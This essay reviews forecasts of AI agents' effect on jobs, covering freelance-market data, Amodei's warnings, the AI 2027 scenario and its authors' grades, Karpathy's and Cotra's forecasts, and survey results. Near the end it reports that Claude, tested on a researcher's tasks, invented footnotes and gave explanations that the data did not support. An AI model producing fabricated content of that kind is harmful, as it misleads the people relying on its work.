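Surveys find that AI has had a small effect on the wider workforce. In S&P Global's survey of companies, the share that had cut staff because of AI during 2025 was 5 percentage points larger than the share that had added staff. The two shares had been equal a year earlier. For 2026, the expected gap was 2 points among all companies and 13 among large ones. These figures count companies rather than jobs, so a company that cut one job counts as much as one that cut a thousand. De Lima and colleagues also caution against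 blaming AI for job losses. Headcount fell at 83% of the 1,200 large listed companies in an S&P index in the year to January 2026, far more than AI could plausibly explain.

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon surveyed 1,250 employed American adults through YouGov in the summer of 2026, and Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) gives the results. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that AI had created, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Dixon points out that the survey left out people without jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and hadn't found another. It also missed graduates who had never been hired.

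US unemployment was 4.1% when the survey began in late July. That rules out mass unemployment, but the rate may understate job losses because the workforce was shrinking and people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. The rate also covers every age group and occupation, so even a large loss of graduate jobs could leave it nearly unchanged.

### Freelancers

Freelance marketplaces should show the effects of AI early. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) observes that a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone.

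AI began to reduce demand for some freelance work well before agents could do much. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, which found that demand for easily automated work fell 21% relative to manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports a smaller effect on freelancers in exposed occupations, who had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. In June 2025, Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, still found that AI was replacing mainly simple, repetitive work, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025).

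The longest study is a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA, summarised in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). It followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, profiles, job histories and ratings together became 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became a better predictor. Clients hiring for exposed work seem to care more about price and less about who does the work.

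Raw counts of postings show much steeper falls. Huxiu, citing the data firm Vollna, reports that writing jobs on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025 and translation jobs by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. Entry-level projects therefore fell by about 13% relative to the market, and this part of the fall best fits Amodei's warning. The market-wide fall could have many causes, including clients moving to other sites.

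The counts also conflict over which jobs AI is hitting. Upwork told investors that the damage was clearest in contracts of $500 or less. But GigRadar (2026), which counts Upwork postings, found that postings for jobs worth over $5,000 fell by 18.8% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, while those for jobs under $100 fell by only 12.2%. This doesn't fit the idea that AI takes the smallest jobs first. Falling prices may explain some of the difference, because a job that would once have been posted at $300 counts as under $100 if the client now offers $90.

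OpenAI and Upwork gave a more optimistic account in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published on 10 November 2026. They found that demand for freelance work was shifting, with clients combining skills in new ways and AI-related projects carrying larger budgets and more hours. The larger budgets don't show whether these projects replaced the work that disappeared, and they don't guarantee better pay over time. Huxiu reported that in the first quarter of 2026, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90%, while average earnings per contract fell 13%.

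More people may also be competing for the work. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. The increase may be overstated, since it is large for a single year and Upwork benefits when freelancing looks popular. But even half that increase would push prices down, regardless of any effect from AI.

### Warnings from a company that sells agents

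Anthropic sells the technology that Amodei and Clinton were describing. A prediction that AI will soon do an employee's work gives employers a reason to try it and investors a reason to fund it. Clinton also said the security of virtual employees was one of the biggest areas for AI companies to invest in. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the host suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's whole public mission marketing.

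Amodei had tried to answer suspicions of a commercial motive in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that he avoided dwelling on AI's benefits partly because it could sound like propaganda. His explanation doesn't rule out such a motive, since alarming forecasts can also advertise a product. But warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs is a strange way to sell it, because the warning invites regulation and gives workers a reason to oppose the product. A commercial motive is a reason to check the forecasts closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

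Amodei judged his own record generously. In a later interview he told Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the direction that coding took. That margin is small for a trend over a decade, but for forecasts due in six or twelve months it is at least as long as the forecast period, so with that much tolerance a forecast could not be marked wrong when it came due.

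Another defence of the warning about jobs is that Amodei meant to prevent what he predicted. He wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* to "jolt people awake", and in the earlier essay he argued that people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. If governments and companies act on such a warning and the jobs survive, the warning will have worked even though the forecast was wrong. Amodei also told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he was "totally fine" with people making fun of him if his warnings came to look silly, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

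The defence is reasonable, but it only works if someone acted to prevent the job losses. A hiring subsidy that kept graduates in work would support it. If the jobs are still there in 2030 because agents couldn't do them, or because companies never trusted agents to try, the warning was mistaken. The defence also doesn't apply to the forecasts about code and virtual employees, which Amodei and Clinton presented as descriptions of what was coming, not as outcomes to prevent.

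## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' own grades

In April 2025, a few weeks before Amodei's warning about office jobs, five authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It describes a scenario in which AI agents go from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to systems that beat the best people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland came from competitive forecasting, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the team's material into readable prose. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

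The authors set the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo thought it the most likely single year. His median, the date by which he gave the event a 50% chance, was already 2028, because he gave a lot of probability to much later years. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that other team members had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

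*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, lists newspapers that compared the authors' old most likely year with their new medians and so overstated how far they had pushed back their forecast. The post also records that in November 2023 Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

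### Stumbling agents in 2025

In the mid-2025 section of AI 2027, "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents check with the user before buying anything and "struggle to get widespread usage". ChatGPT agent, which came out in July 2025 and soon lost most of its users, fits that description well.

AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would do better, taking instructions over Slack or Teams and making large changes on their own, "sometimes saving hours or even days". It also predicted that they would bungle tasks and that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month. By early September 2025, Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, so many customers found it worth paying for, though few seem to have used it through Slack or Teams.

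*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, estimated that progress was about a month behind the scenario. It also pointed out that these were the easiest predictions to verify. They were also fairly easy to make, because OpenAI was already selling Operator when the scenario came out.

Both predictions came true. Altman's forecast for software in the same year was only partly met, because he had described a more capable agent.

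### A scatterbrained employee

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-1 to speed up its own research in early 2026. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating an unfamiliar video game. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

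That describes the agents of early 2026 well. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), in May Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the children's game Pokémon Red, after about 112,000 steps. The agents in XLANG Lab's office tests had the same trouble with long tasks.

In the same passage, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, 50% faster than it would without AI. The authors assumed that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the rest, so if AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by m, it multiplies the speed of overall progress by (1 + m)/2. A 50% speedup means m is 1.5, which makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, tested their forecasting model on the assumption that AI had made overall progress 1.2 times as fast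 by May 2026. That makes m about 1.4, so the prediction was close but a few months early.

### "AI Takes Some Jobs"

By late 2026 in the AI 2027 scenario, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a lot. AI 2027 also predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a 10,000-person protest in Washington, but neither would show much about how well agents work.

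The general claim has come true on a small scale, since Dixon's survey found some workers who had lost a job to AI and others who had found one that AI created. "Turmoil" is harder to score. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had been falling by almost 4% a year, but most readers would expect turmoil to be worse than that, and AI may not have caused all of the fall.

### The cheap remote worker

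In the scenario, something like a remote worker arrives in July 2027, after several technical advances. That January, OpenBrain begins training Agent-2 almost continuously and updates the model every day. The company pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and these recordings form part of the training data.

Two breakthroughs follow in March, one of which is a new kind of memory. A model that keeps notes in words can pass very little information from one step of its thinking to the next. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers, which could hold more than a thousand times as much. When they wrote the scenario, the authors thought no leading company had used this idea in its main models.

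The other breakthrough improves how models learn from their own best work. OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies and keeps the best answer, then trains a new model to reach equally good answers with less computation. Repeating the two steps produces better and better models. The method already worked for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. In the story, it spreads to work that takes judgement to assess, including most office work.

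Agent-3 can do any coding task that OpenBrain's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. But algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because researchers still need computing power for experiments and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still "better than the typical OpenBrain employee". Companies almost stop hiring programmers. Consultants who help businesses integrate AI do very well, so Agent-3-mini isn't quite a drop-in worker. Aschenbrenner expected a true remote worker to make most of that integration unnecessary.

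Better memory and continuous learning would help with the kind of forgetting that caused problems for Luna. The story's success so far is weak evidence that these advances will arrive on time, because its authors wrote the 2025 and 2026 passages mostly by extending existing trends in a straight line. Events from 2027 onwards depend on AI speeding up AI research, which they considered much less predictable.

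| Passage | Date in the story | Level | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-assistant agents appear but struggle to find users | Mid-2025 | Ability and trust | Met |
| Coding agents make large changes alone but are unreliable | Mid-2025 | Ability and trust | Met |
| The best agent is like a scatterbrained employee | Early 2026 | Ability | Met |
| AI makes a leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Early 2026 | Effect | Partly met |
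| AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers' job market is in turmoil | Late 2026 | Effect | Partly met |
| A cheap remote worker is better than a typical AI company employee | July 2027 | Ability | Not yet due |
| Companies almost stop hiring programmers | July 2027 | Effect | Not yet due |

### A multiplier for each prediction

The scenario's authors graded its first year in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

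SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, had one of the most disappointing results. The best score was 72% when AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, a rise of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a rise of 2.5 points. The simplest multiplier is therefore 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19. Dividing 74.5 by 85 would overstate progress, at 0.88, because it counts the 72% that models could already do.

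Comparing predicted and actual dates also gives a multiplier. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that valuation, a third of the predicted pace. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The authors concluded that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. They got the 65% by averaging over categories. If they had averaged the 15 individual predictions instead, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which would then have had too much influence on the result. Averaging over categories is clearly better for judging progress toward remote workers, because companies can buy all the chips in the forecast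 and still fail to build a useful agent.

The choice of baseline mattered as much. METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model that led to the story's dates. It had grown only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

The lowest multiplier was for how much AI speeds up research, and it may be too harsh. When the authors wrote the story, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The authors had therefore started from too high an estimate, and one of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that correcting it, more than slow progress during the year, accounted for the low grade. Better measurements will be hard to get. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that many developers now have agents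 working on several tasks at once, so timing a single task no longer shows how much time they save.

The authors then used the 65% figure to push back the story's dates. The most dramatic part begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin about 32 months after publication, in December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved the start to mid-2028. The calculation assumes one multiplier fits every part of the story, although the individual results ranged from far behind to slightly ahead.

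In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the story again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. This grade is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the authors had dropped the old benchmark predictions and some predictions about computing power. Removing a result as poor as the one for SWE-bench raises the average even if nothing else improves. The authors judged the early 2026 passage "very on-point" but counted mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI companies' research as it does in the story.

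### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI 2027 predicts three numbers for the end of 2026: the leading AI company's revenue, its valuation, and the length of software tasks that agents can complete.

| Forecast | Latest comparison | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of $55 billion | About $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) | Met |
| Valuation of $2.5 trillion | About $2.2 trillion (Anthropic, 4 December) | Not yet due |
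| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | Needs much faster growth than the trend at the start of the year | Not yet due |

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. The scenario also gives revenue of $35 billion for the whole of 2026. The growth rates in Fortune's report imply that Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months, so it has almost certainly passed $35 billion too.

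The valuation is closer to the forecast than it was in 2025. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, the Associated Press reported. By 4 December, according to Fortune, its shares stood about 45% above their offer price, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. The shares would need to rise about another 15% by the end of the month for the company to reach $2.5 trillion.

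Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that agents have become employees. A company pays for an agent's work whether or not an employee has to check every line of it. An agent that takes six attempts may even earn its maker more than one that succeeds on its first. AI revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, while most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect from AI at their own firms.

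The time horizon forecast looks much harder to meet. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon at the start of 2026, about five hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about one hour on the curve used earlier. To reach three working weeks, or 120 hours, the 80% horizon would have to double almost seven times in a year, or once in less than two months. In April the authors estimated that it was doubling about every four months, which would bring it to only about eight hours after three doublings. The faster pace is conceivable because the authors' model assumed that doublings would speed up, but METR's tests also become less informative as models grow too capable for them.

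An agent with a three-week horizon would still need a lot of management, since it would fail at one in five projects of that length. The horizon would also be little guide to how well the agent worked with a manager or colleagues, which METR's tests barely cover.

### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

The authors now forecast a milestone they call the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Their first method was to extend the trend in METR's time horizons until the horizons seemed long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough.

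In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. If an agent starts with an 80% horizon of one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes between 12 and 13 doublings, or about 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. In this simplified calculation, the two changes in judgement bring the date forward by about two years with no change in the agent's starting horizon.

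By August the authors preferred a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They assumed that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. The wait for the Automated Coder is then d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months, where u is the current uplift, U is the uplift the Automated Coder needs, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

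The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is the hardest of the three numbers to measure:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in a later METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The dates use Kokotajlo's values for the other two numbers. METR thought its own result was too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their speed-up. The speed-up they reported rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times in April 2026, but the growth rate is also uncertain because the earlier figure came from a selected group of heavy users and was a different kind of average.

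The last method extends the trend in revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. It requires guessing how much an AI company would earn on reaching the milestone. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

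### Later, then earlier

During 2025 the authors came to expect AGI later than they had at publication. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would include any remote job.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
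| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's reasons for the delay included corrections to the team's model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed developers down. In April 2026, both authors reversed direction. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had continued to grow fast with new models, and by February Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. In August, they moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

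FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been more cautious from the start. Its forecasters worked with the authors' models in 2025 but put their median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder, in 2032. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at the AI companies and government intervention to slow progress. For most of 2025 the authors moved towards that view, but FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, published in April 2026, brought the company's own date forward to 2031.

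Much of that review is about hacking and politics. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover serious security flaws, and had limited access to the model to about 40 organisations. The skill emerged from general improvements in coding, much as it does in the story. FutureSearch also compared the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic with a scene in which OpenBrain sidelines individual employees who care about AI safety, but the match is loose. These parallels make the story as a whole more believable, but they are weak evidence about whether an agent could do a bookkeeper's job.

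### The November 2026 update

The authors changed their minds again after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

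Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect 2027 to bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

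This is a big change to base mainly on one assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. When models from other companies are included, the estimate falls to 1.4. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is about 2 to the power of 0.8, where 0.8 is AI's share of the acceleration. Raising 1.4 to the same power gives only 1.3.

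Lifland and colleagues calculate that with a speed-up of 1.7, reality is five months ahead of the story. A cruder comparison gives a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. In the story, it is 2 times as fast with the last version of Agent-1 and 3 times as fast with Agent-2 in January 2027, so reality would be level with the story or slightly ahead. With a speed-up of 1.3, reality would be about half a year behind.

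Other close observers also found the assessment alarming, though they disagreed about the dates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting after failing to react to months of earlier evidence.

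Faster AI research would lead to AI remote workers sooner, but how much sooner depends on whether progress on well-defined tasks carries over to office work. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while a bookkeeper often has to work out what the task is.

The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though Lifland and colleagues call for a slowdown, ideally through an industry-wide pause. If companies do pause in 2027, the lack of an AI that can do all white-collar work by 2028 would not necessarily show that the forecast was wrong.

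## Forecasts that expected slower progress

Several well-informed people expected less of agents than Altman, Amodei or the AI 2027 team did. Their forecasts are harder to score because many of the dates are years away. But most of the forecasters also described what agents could not yet do, or predicted how far they would get within a year, and those claims can be checked now.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

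In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder whom Newport quoted, explained his phrase "the decade of agents" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He used "agent" to mean something "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", which is close to a drop-in remote worker.

Karpathy said that agents lacked enough intelligence, the ability to handle images and other media well, computer use, and continual learning. Without continual learning, you can't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. He thought all this would take about a decade to fix, which puts his forecast at around October 2035. He based the number on experience and intuition rather than a calculation. He had watched people make predictions about AI for some 15 years, thought the problems were hard but solvable, and said that on average "it just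 feels like a decade to me".

He had also just finished nanochat, a simple ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines of code, and coding agents had been little help. He had written his own code for synchronizing eight processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard routine. They did well on routine code that is common online but badly on code nobody had written before. Because AI research depends on such new code, this was one of his reasons for expecting slower progress.

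His view of coding agents changed within two months. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", so he still thought he had been right about the agents of October 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that in December he went from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it, and that by March he had hardly typed a line since. He was wrong to expect the agents to improve slowly, and unfamiliarity can't explain the error, since he was already using Claude and Codex every day.

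Agents have made the most progress on intelligence. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Computer use is partly solved, because agents handle short desktop tasks well but not long ones.

Models still lack continual learning. Karpathy compared it to sleep, when a person seems to turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge, whereas a model starts every session from the same point. Companies now work around this with stored notes and records. In Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*, the head of AI at Arca, which uses agents for financial work, discusses persistent memory and workflows that last for days. But Luna also had notes and did not consult them. *As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI* (Coacci, 2025) also quotes Karpathy as wanting agents to assume less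 and ask when unsure. In XLANG Lab's tests, agents in 2026 still guessed when they should have asked.

Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. In October, he roughly estimated that 20 million people use the best public models for complex projects and only 5,000 can use the laboratories' strongest internal systems, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). He did not withdraw his ten-year forecast in any of these statements or give a new date for an agent that could work as an employee. In February he still thought agents needed human "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight", as The Decoder reports. His forecast is not yet due, but it now looks more likely to prove too slow than it did when he made it, because the change he noticed in coding took weeks.

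### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed 421 responses, mostly from people who found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was hardly sceptical about AI. Most other people would probably have made even lower forecasts in the areas where these respondents underestimated progress.

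| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (short computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
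| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath include results from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. About a third of the ranked forecasters had answered before the announcement, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and some of them were working from much lower scores. On FrontierMath, people who answered before the announcement tended to guess too low, and those who answered afterwards tended to guess slightly too high.

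Respondents expected the SWE-bench score to rise 16 points from o3's level, but it rose 9. AI 2027 was also too optimistic about this test. Respondents underestimated progress on OSWorld, the test closest to ordinary office work, and on Cybench, a hacking test. Some had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because doing so would bring scrutiny.

The forecasters' biggest error was on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. The survey gave them a starting figure that was partly out of date, and Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the corrected starting figure, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating how quickly customers would increase their spending. The forecasters were also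 overconfident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of those forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.)

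Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines sooner. The survey had no question about whether agents would hold a job.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. There are no final results yet. One question is how fast METR's time horizons double. A matching prediction market on Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, uses measurements up to 31 December. A trader there calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months for the year up to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

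### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey despite overestimating most of the benchmarks and forecasting revenue of only $17 billion. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five kinds of task, Cotra gave an easier version about an 80% chance and a harder version about a 20% chance. Cotra scored the forecasts on 13 August in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

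| Task | January odds | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | Not done, but possible by December |
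| Make a passable two-hour visual novel | 80% | Probably done |
| Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | 80% | Done |
| Write a publishable paper in theoretical computer science or maths | 20% | Done in spirit |

Of the ten, only the maths paper clearly proved too conservative. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Some readers doubted that agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper alone. Agents have since proved much harder theorems, so any remaining doubt is about the writing.

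The easier tasks that AI completed early are weaker evidence that the forecasts were too cautious, since Cotra had already thought them likely. Across the whole list, the January odds implied about five successes by the end of December, and AI had completed about four tasks by mid-August. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but added that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

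The party and the wedding come closest to sustained work. Both involve weeks of messages to people who reply late or change their minds, and a budget to keep to. Pokémon also takes a long time, but the game waits for the player and doesn't require coordinating with other people. Agents seem to have every skill the party needs, yet Cotra couldn't find a case of one organising a party from start to finish. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone recording it, and Sol disagreed. Setting up the agent may be more trouble than it's worth for a child's party. Agents were much further from organising a wedding, and Cotra expected weaknesses in reliability and judgement to do real damage on a project of that size.

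### Time horizons that grew too fast

Cotra had also forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By early March that looked too low. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The test set had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra raised the guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could measure it.

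Cotra argued that the measure may stop meaning much at that length. Few projects are a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long, because most large projects divide into pieces of a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Another reason for doubt is that agents still couldn't organise a wedding, even though it divides neatly into a venue, food, photographs and a seating plan.

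Other forecasters expected much slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Growth from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 in December would mean doubling about every seven months. The AI 2027 team had recently estimated a doubling time of four months, which would give about 6.4 hours. Cotra's 100 hours at 50% corresponds to roughly 20 hours at 80%, on the curve used earlier. METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model shortly before the survey closed, so many respondents had probably answered without seeing it.

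### An Epoch researcher's own job

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI spent 30 to 60 minutes getting agents to attempt each of three tasks from Ho's own job. To pass, a result had to be good enough for Ho to use.

| Task | Result in February | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
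| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The article was Epoch's analysis of the AI Digest survey. Claude Opus 4.5 had the questions, the results and earlier articles to use as examples. Its first draft left out some of the questions and explained the poor forecasts on Cybench with claims the data didn't support. Ho gave about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links but made new mistakes, and Ho decided it would be easier to start again.

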